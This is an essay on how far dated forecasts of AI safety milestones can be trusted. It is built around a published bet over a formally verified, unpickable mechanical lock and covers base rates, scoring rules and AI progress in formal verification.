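# How reliable are forecasts and bets that an AI safety milestone will arrive within a few years?

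## The wager on an unpickable lock and the terms needed to judge it

People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often estimate the probability that a method, proof or piece of hardware that would leave the world better protected will exist by a given year. Such an achievement is a safety milestone if someone can check whether it happened. A capability milestone is a dated, checkable achievement in what AI systems can do, such as a particular score on a mathematics test. Forecasts of safety milestones matter because people have to act before they know the outcome, and their plans depend on what they expect. Somebody who expects dangerous AI systems in 2028 and a reliable defence in 2027 will plan differently from somebody who expects the defence in 2040.

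Many of these forecasts are too loosely worded to score. A bet between two researchers over a mechanical lock is an exception, because they published its terms and put money on it.

The bet grew out of *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a post by Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed AI safety. Goldhaber, who posts as bgold, published it on 10 August. The post lists fourteen projects that would use mathematical proof to make software, machines and social institutions safe. Project 8 is a "provably unpickable mechanical lock". Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed to simulate lock designs and ways of picking them, verify human designs, and have AI systems generate new designs that provably no mechanical picking can open.

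The list relies on formal verification, which means a machine-checked mathematical proof that a design meets a written specification. The specification states precisely what the design must do or must never allow. Programmers already have tools for this, and Goldhaber and Omohundro mention Dafny, a programming language with built-in tools for proving that code satisfies its specification. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) goes well beyond code. It argues for building artificial general intelligence that provably satisfies requirements set by humans, and calls this the only path that guarantees control. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), written by a larger group that includes both Goldhaber and Omohundro, describes a wider family of approaches called "guaranteed safe AI". In its scheme, a verifier checks what an AI system plans to do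 against a model of the world and a safety specification.

A lock matters to these people because it is a small case of their whole problem, which is trying to prove that a physical object will keep a certain property even against a clever adversary. For a lock, the property is that nobody gets in without the key. If the method works on a lock, they have some reason to try it on larger machines. If it fails, a lock picker can demonstrate the failure in an afternoon.

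Omohundro also saw a practical use. He noted in the comments that burglars can open many front doors with a "bump key", a key with all its cuts filed down, by inserting it and tapping it with a mallet. In today's locks the same mechanism senses the key's pattern and checks it, and pickers exploit this. He would physically separate sensing from checking, so that the part an attacker can reach holds no information about the correct key.

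### The offer, the refusal and the acceptance

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had turned down an invitation to co-author the guaranteed safe AI paper, answered the post with an offer to bet. He supported the research as part of a varied portfolio, but he thought the paper was too enthusiastic about formal verification and too dismissive of other approaches. He made the same case in a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he welcomed AI-built verified software but denied that it could replace work on AI safety. He found most of the fourteen projects too vague to have an opinion on, but he predicted that nobody would attempt the lock, or that an attempt would fail "at some combination of design, manufacture, or just-being-pickable".

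He offered to bet up to $10,000 of his own money on this at odds of up to 10:1, so a taker had to stake at least $1,000 to win the full sum. The taker had to place the bet by the end of 2024, and it would settle by the end of 2026 or on another agreed date. He made the same offer on a second project, a library of machine-learning methods with proven bounds on their behaviour, and on any other project with a physical component if both sides could agree on the wording.

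Omohundro declined. He wrote that he was not into betting and was claiming only that the projects should happen, not that they would. He saw no huge barriers to them, but he did not call them easy. Readers of research agendas tend to miss the difference between saying that something should exist and forecasting that it will. A proposal becomes a forecast only when its author attaches a probability and a date to it, and Omohundro attached neither to the lock.

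Goldhaber accepted. Both bettors described the lock as a "compact crux", meaning a single question that much of a wider disagreement depends on. Quinn Dougherty, who writes a monthly newsletter on guaranteed safe AI, similarly wrote in *September 2024 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that worked examples help people find out faster where they differ. After some bargaining over conditions, the bettors settled on Goldhaber's 1,000 dollars against Hatfield-Dodds's 10,000. They seem to have agreed the other terms by 14 October 2024, when a comment elsewhere on LessWrong linked to Goldhaber's acceptance of them.

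### The terms

Hatfield-Dodds drafted the conditions. They allow three results, one of which he can reach by two routes.

| Result | Condition | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 | No formally verified design for a mechanical lock exists, or the proof does not rule out mechanical picking, or manufacturers have made fewer than three consistent physical copies | Goldhaber pays 1,000 dollars |
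| Hatfield-Dodds wins by the end of 2027 | Somebody picks such a lock | Goldhaber pays 1,000 dollars |
| Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 | Experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock, for instance in an open challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON, and have failed | Hatfield-Dodds pays 10,000 dollars |
| Neutral | It is unclear whether anyone produced the locks, or nobody credible tried to pick one | Each donates half his stake (500 and 5,000 dollars) to a charity they both accept |

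So the lock has to exist by the end of 2026, and the pickers then have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Shortening this to "an unpickable lock by 2027" blurs two deadlines a year apart. The earlier deadline is harder for Goldhaber, because he loses unless design, proof and manufacture are all complete by then.

The lock's design must also allow at least a thousand distinct keys that are secure against picking, although nobody has to manufacture a thousand versions. The people who try to pick the lock must have the design in advance. Hatfield-Dodds argued that because detailed schematics of ordinary locks are widely known, a lock that survived only because its workings were secret would not be evidence of a better design.

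Goldhaber objected only to the requirement for three copies. If someone used the method to prototype a single lock but could not work out how to manufacture it at scale, he would still consider that an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a lock its makers can produce only once is not practically usable. He added that if somebody bent a part a few hours into a public challenge and the key no longer turned, the test would be over unless there was a spare. Goldhaber gave way, and so accepted a bet on something narrower than the claim he cared about. He would have lost 1,000 dollars even if someone had built a lone prototype with a sound proof, which would have vindicated much of his view of the research.

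The terms do not define picking. One commenter wanted at least a rough definition first, and suggested that a custom device that opens the lock without damage, in a way no traditional lock-picker would think of, should probably count unless it is a robot arm that takes the master key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another asked about an electronic key-shaped tool with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors. Omohundro answered that any formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. A third participant thought it a mistake to settle the definition before the bet, because every specification has holes its writers did not foresee and finding a good one is a large part of the work. This participant wanted an arbiter to judge afterwards whether the definition in the proof was adequate. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) stresses that, for software, a proof shows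 that a design meets its specification but not that the specification matches the world.

The bettors settled on roughly that arrangement. They named a LessWrong user, Raemon, as arbiter, with the team at Lightcone, which runs the site, as a substitute. Raemon accepted and said he would probably defer to a majority vote of that team, since he was not very informed about the field. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the later judgement of people who are not lock experts. If somebody opens a proposed lock with an odd device, the dispute will be about whether that counts as picking it.

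### What Goldhaber needs to happen

In the August 2024 issue of *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dougherty sketched one path, by no means the only one, that ends with Hatfield-Dodds paying out:

1. Someone expresses the relevant physics, at a fine enough grain, in a formal language that a proof checker can handle.
2. On that basis someone builds a library of the basic elements of mechanical engineering.
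3. The library supports a toolkit for designing locks.
4. A person or a language model that is very good with the toolkit writes a specification, L, of a lock.
5. Someone states the theorem to prove: for every trajectory t through the simulated physics, if t leaves L open, then t is the use of the right key.
6. Someone or something writes the proof, which Dougherty expected to be enormous, in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.
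7. A workshop makes the lock.
8. Everyone who tries to pick it fails.

The theorem in step 5 can be written briefly as ∀t: L(t) = open → t = key. It is hard to prove because "for every" includes every movement that the simulated physics permits, even those no burglar has thought of, so testing a thousand ways of jiggling a pin is not enough.

Dougherty placed nearly all the serious research in the first two steps and regarded the rest as largely a demonstration of it. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so if step 1 models the physics at the wrong level of detail, most of the library built on it is lost. Each time the designers revise L, they also break most of the proof. Dougherty claimed no knowledge of mechanical engineering, so the sketch is better evidence about how the proof would work than about how the lock would be built.

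### From odds to a probability

The odds of a bet translate directly into a probability. The implied probability is the one at which the bet breaks even, and the rule for it is

implied probability = stake / (stake + winnings).

Goldhaber risks 1,000 dollars to win 10,000, so he breaks even if his chance of winning is 1,000 / 11,000 = 1/11, or 9.1 percent. If he made eleven such bets and won one, he would gain 10,000 dollars once, lose 1,000 dollars ten times, and finish where he began. Hatfield-Dodds, on the other side, breaks even if his chance of winning is 10,000 / 11,000, or 90.9 percent. Odds of 10:1 therefore correspond to 9.1 percent, not 10 percent, just as odds of 3:1 correspond to 25 percent, not a third. This calculation leaves out the neutral result, which moves the break-even point slightly.

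Dougherty reminded readers at the time that, at 10:1 odds, the bet can have a positive expected value for Goldhaber even if he thinks the lock will probably fail.

He later came to think it less likely, telling Hatfield-Dodds in a comment that his probability had "fallen below 10%". He had expected at least one relevant project combining physical engineering and computing to start in the previous six months, but none had, and he now doubted that the lock would arrive in time. He did not concede, because he was unsure how far AI help alone might advance the work. He wrote the comment no later than 16 April 2025, when it was already among Goldhaber's published comments, and the reference to six months suggests he wrote it early that year.

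Another of his comments helps explain why he held on. When guaranteed safe AI was called vaporware, he answered that the paper had been out for less than a year and that several researchers meant to do conceptual work first. He said they planned to use coming advances in AI-assisted coding and in autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics or requirements into a form that a computer can check. If those tools do most of the labour, a late start matters less than it would in ordinary engineering.

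"Below 10 percent" is too imprecise to show whether Goldhaber would have taken the same bet again, because 9.5 percent is still above the break-even point and 5 percent is well under it. He presumably started at 10 percent or more, but he stated no opening probability in his exchange with Hatfield-Dodds, and Dougherty's account gives none. The 20 percent used for the lock is therefore an illustration. It is a little over twice the break-even probability, so somebody who believed it should find the bet attractive but still expect to lose four times out of five.

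### How to tell a good number from a bad one

Resolution is the decision about what happened, made under rules fixed in advance. A forecast can't be scored until it is resolved. For example, if only two matching locks exist at the end of 2026, the bet resolves for Hatfield-Dodds, no matter how good the proof is.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 20 percent to each of fifty events is well calibrated if about ten of them happen. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, so nobody can tell from the lock wager alone whether Goldhaber or anyone else is well calibrated.

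The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 20 percent forecast that a lock will qualify scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if none does and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if one does. Someone who forecasts 50 percent for everything scores 0.25 every time.

Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If two of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each a 20 percent chance averages 0.16, one who said 5 percent averages about 0.18, and one who said 40 percent averages 0.20. The forecast that matches the frequency gets the lowest score, which is the best, so overconfidence and excessive caution both worsen a forecaster's average in the long run.

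In the short run, the score is weak evidence of whose forecast was better. Suppose a sceptic gives the lock a 5 percent chance, a believer gives it 20 percent, and no lock appears. The sceptic wins with the lower score, 0.0025 against 0.04, but the sceptic's view made that outcome only about 1.2 times as likely as the believer's did (0.95 against 0.80). A successful lock would be much stronger evidence, because the believer gave it four times the probability that the sceptic did.

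A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, and forecasters use it as a first estimate for a new case. For example, if 3 of 30 research groups that promised a new device by a set year had delivered it on time, the base rate would be 10 percent. The 30 groups would be the reference class, which is the set of past cases the forecaster counts from.

Which class the lock belongs to is open to argument. One commenter on the post noted that formal verification of hardware is an old field, with published systems from the early 1980s and large grants from Intel in the 1990s after a notorious fault in its Pentium chip. That history might encourage Goldhaber. But Omohundro, who favoured the project, pointed out that chip companies had mostly verified the correctness of digital circuits, which leaves many physical attacks uncovered. Attacks on a mechanical lock are all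 physical, so the successes with chips may belong to a different class.

People disagree in four main ways about how to treat a figure like 20 percent. Some start from the base rate, which is how often comparable dated predictions have come true, and move away from it only for good reason. Others reason from trends and causes, looking at how fast the tools are improving, which steps remain and whether anyone is working on them. Advocates of betting want forecasters to put up money, because the risk of losing it gives them a reason to drop claims made for effect. Still others distrust the number altogether, because a single percentage for an event with no close precedent can look precise while being based on very little evidence.

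## The case for starting from how often dated predictions come true

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that someone predicting how long a task will take can use two kinds of information. Singular information is about the task itself, such as its steps and likely obstacles, while distributional information is about how long similar tasks took. Dougherty's eight steps from a formal model of physics to a lock that nobody can pick are singular information. A count of how many inventions promised for a given year arrived by then would be distributional. Planners tend to work from the steps and neglect the count. Advocates of base rates want them to start with the count and then look at the details.

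According to *Planning for the planning fallacy*, a paper for project managers, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo turned the idea into a procedure in 2003. The planner collects a reference class of similar projects, works out how, say, their cost or duration varied, and compares the new project with that distribution. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, applied a simpler version with colleagues. They compared the predicted and actual costs of many finished projects to work out how much planners should add to a new estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, is blunter in *Planning Fallacy*. He advises planners to ask how long similar projects took, ignore whatever is special about their own, and accept the answer even if it "sounds hideously long".

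Philip Tetlock came to base rates by scoring experts' predictions about politics and economics one to 25 years ahead. He wrote that their accuracy declined toward chance five years out. If knowing the details stops helping after a few years, a forecaster has little left to rely on besides the base rate. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found the decline smaller than he had assumed. He notes in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that in a later Tetlock project the best forecasters still did substantially better than chance about a year before a question closed. The lock bet's first deadline came a little over two years after the bet was agreed, which puts it between the one-year and five-year horizons.

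### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky called it the "planning fallacy" when people are confident that their own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested this in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) with 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing their honours theses. The students gave their best guess of when they would submit, as well as the dates they would expect if everything went as well as it possibly could and as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when they actually submitted.

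The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took 55.5 days on average. Of the 37 students, 11 (29.7 percent) finished by their best-guess date, and slightly more than half missed even their worst-case date. The averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later.

Students who predicted they would take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77), so the predictions ranked the students roughly correctly, even though they were too short overall. A base rate can correct that kind of error. A supervisor who knew that earlier classes had taken about 1.6 times as long as they predicted could multiply each new estimate by 1.6 and keep the students' ranking.

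In a later experiment in the series, the bias disappeared when Buehler and colleagues told people to connect their predictions to relevant past experience. In another, observers who predicted someone else's finishing time drew more on past experience but predicted a later finish than actually occurred, so outsiders can be too pessimistic.

Nearly all the students eventually finished their theses, so the main question was how late they would be. But a provably unpickable lock may never exist, and multiplying a schedule by 1.6 does not allow for that possibility.

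### How old technology forecasts turned out

Several researchers have checked how many old technology forecasts came true. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues did this in a project for the US Defense Department, published as *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Mullins, a member of that group, extended the method to population, energy and the economy at Open Philanthropy's request. His *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) covers only forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Kott and Perconti checked 1990s forecasts of what armies would have by 2020 in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). Richard Albright had a panel grade a well-known list by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Leech, at the consultancy Arb Research,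 graded the nonfiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022).

| Study | Sample | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 300 technology forecasts | The event came close to the forecast year, within 30 percent of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
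| Mullins | 435 forecasts from 16 documents | The same rule | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Albright | 100 innovations called "very likely" in 1967 for the rest of the century | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 forecasts from five publications | The technology existed somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% or better |
| Leech | Hundreds of predictions, nearly all for 30 or more years ahead | Graders judged the prediction correct | About half for Asimov and for Clarke, about 35% for Heinlein |

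Much of the spread comes from how forecasts are scored. Under the 30 percent rule, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. An event in 1995 is a miss, even though a bet that it would happen "by 2000" would have won. Of the 423 forecasts that Mullins kept for statistical analysis, 236 (56 percent) had come true at some time. A bettor needs to know how many had come true by the stated date. Mullins found that forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late, so that share is very roughly 30 percent, or more if many events happened exactly on time.

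Mullins also found that forecasts extending quantitative trends succeeded 48 percent of the time (38 of 80), while those drawn from expert opinion succeeded 16 percent of the time (10 of 61). But 60 of those 61 came from a single study that the RAND Corporation published in 1964, so the 16 percent mostly reflects one report. Fye and colleagues had found that experts were the best at predicting whether something would happen, even if they were worse at predicting when. In Mullins's sample, experts were worse than trend analysts at predicting whether, too. Of the events the experts predicted, 19 of 58 had happened at any time, compared with 52 of 78 for the trend analysts.

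Mullins's test does not support her conclusion that every method beat an uninformed guess, which she calculated would succeed 21 percent of the time. The test started from the assumption that a method was at least as good as guessing, so it could only have shown that the method was worse. Muehlhauser did not find the 21 percent benchmark convincing.

The two studies also differ on how accuracy changes with the forecast horizon. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply beyond ten years, whereas Mullins found success rates of 34, 33 and 36 percent at ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years. Both used the same rule for judging success, so the difference presumably comes from the forecasts. Open Philanthropy had chosen Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigour. The shorter-horizon forecasts in Fye and colleagues' study are the closest match for a claim about the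 next few years. Their hit rate of just under 40 percent is respectable, because the rule counts a two-year forecast as correct only if it is off by no more than about seven months.

Kott and Perconti were more lenient. They asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge the forecasts. A technology counted, however early it had arrived, if a system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally, in any developed country. They made some forecasts harder to satisfy by removing hedges, but they also dropped vague forecasts. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, acknowledge that the 76 percent depends on how one defines an accurate forecast. Some of the original forecasters were army officers or advised the Pentagon, so a few of their predictions may have come true because their readers paid for the work, and the lock has no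 such customer.

Accuracy also depends on the subject of the forecast. Albright's panel judged about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, but less than about half of those in every other field. Kott and Perconti likewise found a large difference in accuracy between forecasts about information technologies and those about technologies meant to have physical effects. The lock bet involves both kinds of technology, since it requires a proof in software and then a physical lock that behaves as the proof assumes.

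The science-fiction writers' results show how much a hit rate depends on what people choose to predict. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had asked for the study because critics often told him that long-range forecasting was hopeless. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, whose correct predictions were often detailed and far from obvious. He thought little of Heinlein, whose 35 percent hit rate included credit for predicting that there would be no time travel. Dan Luu graded a different set of futurists in *Futurist predictions* and was much harsher, putting the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3 percent.

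Muehlhauser had hoped to learn from such studies how far to trust long-range forecasts, but he learned little. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. In one from 1964, "reliable weather forecasts" were expected between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate "reliable" was. Others are precise but hard to check, and Mullins's team could verify only 435 of the 761 forecasts it thought clear enough to assess. Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities. Without them, we can't tell whether someone whose predictions came true half the time was 50 percent confident and well calibrated, or 90 percent confident and badly calibrated.

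Muehlhauser's other complaints are about what the hit rates mean. Without a simple benchmark, such as extending the previous trend, a high rate may only show that the questions were easy. Most forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since nobody seems to have planned to check. Few studies can show why one method did better than another, because people use different methods for different subjects. Past forecasts may also differ from the ones a reader cares about now. He advised against drawing major conclusions from Mullins's study, although he had commissioned it. These faults can raise or lower a hit rate, so 35 percent is a rough figure, but they don't justify replacing it with 80 percent.

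### Dated predictions about AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, 95 of which could be turned into a date for machines with human-level abilities. The most common prediction, whoever made it, was that such machines were 15 to 25 years away. All the predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 had failed, and the newer ones were much like them. That record is poor but incomplete, because a prediction of "15 to 25 years" made in 2012 refers to the period from 2027 to 2037.

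Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. They now acknowledge that this result came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the error to a column that recorded how people had reached their predictions, which Armstrong and Sotala misread as recording who was an expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts.

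In a more careful comparison, Armstrong found that 54 percent of predictions by researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The data were sparse, but the researchers working on general intelligence were the most optimistic about reaching it soon. AI Impacts, a research group, suggests that optimists are more likely to become experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. A base rate drawn from published forecasts of safety milestones is likely to have a similar bias, because people who propose a project usually believe in it.

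### Forecasting sites and prizes

Forecasting sites such as Metaculus (where people forecast for points), Manifold (play money) and Polymarket (real money) look like a better source of base rates, because their questions have dates and rules for resolution. But the share of "will X happen by date Y" questions that resolved yes depends heavily on how people wrote them. If a site splits an election with ten candidates into ten questions, one resolves yes and nine resolve no. If someone asks whether a system will pass a test by 2025, by 2026, by 2027 and by 2028, and it passes in 2028, that one event counts as one yes and three noes. If nobody breaks a record by the deadline, a question about whether it will be broken resolves no, while a question about whether it will still stand resolves yes.

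Timing distorts the share in the other direction, because a question can resolve yes as soon as the event happens but usually can't resolve no until its deadline. Suppose 100 questions have a deadline three years away, and 30 of the events will happen in time. If 15 have happened halfway through, 100 percent of the resolved questions are yeses, although the final rate will be 30 percent. This especially affects AI questions, because so many are recent and have distant deadlines. The remedy is to include only questions whose deadlines have passed, count one question per event, and keep only those that ask whether something new will happen over a similar period.

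Technical prizes with deadlines are closer to the lock, since somebody has specified an object or a performance and offered money for it. Six well-known ones ended as follows:

- Charles Lindbergh won the Orteig Prize for a non-stop flight between New York and Paris in 1927, after the first five-year offer had lapsed and Raymond Orteig had renewed it.
- A private team won the Ansari X Prize for crewed spaceflight in October 2004, shortly before its funding ran out.
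- No vehicle finished the first DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless cars, in 2004. A team from Stanford won the repeat in 2005.
- A team won the Netflix Prize for better film recommendations in 2009, two years before the contest could have closed.
- The Google Lunar X Prize for a private Moon landing expired in 2018 with no winner, after several extensions.
- The organisers of the Archon Genomics X Prize cancelled it in 2013, because they thought that commercial gene sequencing had overtaken it.

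Of the six prizes, two were won on time, two were won only after a renewal or a second attempt, one expired, and one was never decided. Under a fixed deadline like Goldhaber's, two of the six would have paid out. The list is short and consists of prizes people remember, which probably favours those that were won. A fairer count would include every prize a given sponsor had announced.

### From a count to a probability

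Small counts need some care. All seven forecasts that Mullins checked from a 1983 report on agriculture had succeeded, but nobody should conclude that the eighth was certain. The usual correction is the rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After s successes in n cases, the probability that the next case succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule assumes that, before any cases are in, every underlying success rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The estimate is then the average of p, weighted by how well each value explains the count:

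Suppose s of n past dated predictions came true. If each prediction has the same unknown chance p of coming true, independently of the others, and every value of p from 0 to 1 is considered equally likely beforehand, then the probability that the next prediction comes true is ∫₀¹ pˢ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp / ∫₀¹ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp = (s + 1) / (n + 2).

In effect, the forecaster adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Seven successes out of seven become 8/9, or 89 percent, and the prizes' two out of six become 3/8, or 37.5 percent. The correction hardly matters in a large sample, so Mullins's 47 successes in 128 technology forecasts give 37 percent with or without it.

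With no cases at all, the rule gives one half. That is far too generous for an invention that nobody has attempted and that needs a long chain of steps to succeed. A forecaster can do better by borrowing from a broader class. If the broad class has a base rate b, and the forecaster treats it as worth k imaginary cases, the estimate becomes

(s + k × b) / (n + k).

Laplace's rule is the special case where b is one half and k is 2. Suppose four teams have tried to build a comparable device and none delivered on time, while about 35 percent of technology forecasts in general succeed, so b is 0.35. If k is 4, the estimate is 1.4/8, or 17.5 percent. A forecaster who thinks the broad class closely resembles the new case might set k to 10, which gives 3.5/14, or 25 percent.

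Sometimes two reference classes give different rates and neither class contains the other. If one suggests 5 percent and the other 35 percent, the plain average is 20 percent, and giving the first class twice the weight lowers it to 15. Some forecasters instead multiply the two odds and take the square root, which here gives about 14 percent. This method gives more weight to a class in which success is very rare. The choice of method matters little when the rates are close together, but a great deal when one of them is near zero.

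### Can a forecaster pick the class to suit the answer?

Critics object that someone who wants a high probability can always find a reference class that supports it. Armstrong and Sotala describe how Kurzweil predicted exponential progress in AI by grouping it with computer chips and hard drives, whose performance had improved exponentially. Optimists and pessimists about the lock can likewise each interpret the history of hardware verification to support their own view.

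Even the starting date is a choice. By the same reasoning as Laplace's rule, if something has not happened for n years, the chance that it happens in the next m years is m / (n + m + 1). Counting from ten years ago gives a chance of 2/13, or about 15 percent, for the next two years, while counting from forty years ago gives 2/43, or about 5 percent. Philosophers call the general difficulty of choosing which cases to count the reference class problem.

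The feeling that a case is different is poor evidence that it is, although Kahneman and Tversky knew that past cases can seem too different from each other to compare. When Buehler and colleagues asked people why they had missed earlier deadlines, people tended to blame outside events that were unlikely to recur, so they saw no reason to change their next prediction. A forecaster who rejects every unfavourable class of past cases because of its special circumstances may be making the same mistake.

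The best reply to the critics is to use several plausible reference classes and report the range. Of the studies in the table, only Kott and Perconti's, which scored leniently, found an overall hit rate much above half, and the low figures are around 15 percent. Anyone who gives a dated technical prediction an 80 percent chance therefore needs a specific reason, such as a strong trend in computing or a builder who already has the money. The classes with hit rates near 80 percent are Kott and Perconti's military technologies, which earned partial credit, and Albright's computing forecasts, and anyone who relies on one of them has to show that the new prediction belongs in it.

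The bottom of the range is less useful for judging the lock, because most of the forecasts in these samples were of things the forecasters expected to happen. Kahn and Wiener called their hundred innovations "very likely", and fewer than half came true. Nobody called the lock very likely. Omohundro declined to forecast it, and Goldhaber accepted a bet that needed only a 9.1 percent chance to break even. Hit rates for confident forecasts are therefore better treated as an upper limit on the lock's chances than as a central estimate, and 5 percent and 20 percent are both below that limit. Choosing between those two figures would require a base rate from a list of proposed inventions, including the many that nobody expected to see built.

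## The case for reasoning from trends and causes

Forecasters who reason from trends and causes think past success rates can be misleading, because even a complete list of proposed inventions would describe a world in which people did all the work. If a machine takes over the slowest part of a job, the share of past projects that finished on time mostly reflects an obstacle that is going away. These forecasters prefer to ask what delayed past projects, how fast that obstacle is shrinking, and what other obstacles remain.

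Formal verification suits this argument because its main obstacle has been labour. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, was finished in 2009 and took specialists about 20 person-years, or roughly half a working day per line. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that most verification still happens in research projects because proofs are hard to write, and he expects AI to bring it into ordinary software engineering. If he is right, the number of teams that verified a large program on schedule before 2025 is a poor guide to what teams can do once AI systems write most of the proof.

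There is also a causal reason to expect AI to be good at this work. A proof checker rejects flawed proofs, so an AI system can keep trying, using the error messages, and nobody has to trust it. Max Tegmark, co-author of *Provably safe systems*, made this argument in a 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, saying that finding a proof can be extremely hard but 300 lines of Python are enough to check one. ARIA, a British government research funder, likewise wrote in a 2026 call for proposals that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", as quoted in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). Checkers can have errors too, and people have bet on how many will be found in Lean's.

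### How to make a trend forecast

The forecaster first chooses a quantity that the milestone depends on and that people have measured in the same way more than once. The forecaster then fits a trend to those measurements, decides what level the milestone needs, and calculates when the trend will reach it. Some steps towards the milestone will not follow the trend, and the forecaster must estimate those separately.

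For a quantity with no upper limit, such as the length of program that AI can verify, the usual assumption is that it doubles at regular intervals. The waiting time is then

time = doubling time × log₂(level needed / level now).

A success rate can't double forever, because its maximum is 100 percent. Forecasters therefore often fit a trend to the odds of success, p / (1 − p), which can keep growing as the success rate p approaches 1.

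Tegmark reported that AI systems' success at verifying existing programs had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year. The figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark and Dougherty co-wrote. They are results on DafnyBench, a set of 782 Dafny programs with specifications, for which the AI system has to supply the missing proof. In June 2024 the best model verified 68 percent of the programs. By September 2025, about fifteen months later, the best single model verified 89 percent. The 96 percent is the share of programs that at least one of several models verified, so it is not comparable with the 68.

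That difference greatly changes the forecast. Going from 68 to 89 percent raises the odds of success from about 2.1 to 8.1, a doubling time of nearly eight months. Going from 68 to 96 percent raises them to 24, a doubling time of just over four months. If the milestone is 99 percent, or odds of 99, the slower trend reaches it in January 2028 and the faster one in June 2026. Both calculations draw a line through only two points, which always fits perfectly and so can't show how much the growth varies.

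Deciding what level the milestone requires is often even harder. Dougherty expected the lock's proof to be enormous, but nobody knows how long it would be. This uncertainty matters less than it seems to if AI progress is exponential, because a proof ten times longer than expected requires only 3.3 more doublings. If the length of proof AI could handle doubled every eight months, the delay would be about 27 months. A twenty-year forecast could still be right despite that delay, but the lock bet allowed just over 26 months between the agreement on terms and the first deadline.

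### What AI systems can prove

Bursuc and colleagues also tested a harder task, which they call vericoding. The AI system receives only a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. In his talk, Tegmark reported success rates of 82 percent for Dafny, 44 percent for Rust and 27 percent for Lean. The Rust tasks used Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. These rates again count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, and the best single models did noticeably worse.

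| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Rust (Verus) | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean somebody has to set out the argument. Dougherty's sketch of the lock project uses Lean, so the bottom row is the closest to what Goldhaber needs. The models could probably have done better than that row shows, because Bursuc and colleagues used ordinary models with no special training and mostly allowed five attempts per task, whereas a person working in Lean sees the state of the proof throughout.

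The test was easier than real work in other ways too. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code, and longer solutions failed more often. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successes by hand and found that about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations from another language, so those proofs were valid but for a different task from the one intended.

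In March 2026, Theodore Ehrenborg, one of the benchmark's authors, presented early results on a larger program, a cryptography library in everyday use in which some functions take a human expert days to verify. GPT-5-mini, a small model, reproduced 17 of 65 Lean proofs, or 26 percent (Lummis, 2026, *GSAI Seminar March 2026*). It had solved under 6 percent of the short Lean tasks the year before, but the problems and set-ups differ too much for the comparison to show a trend.

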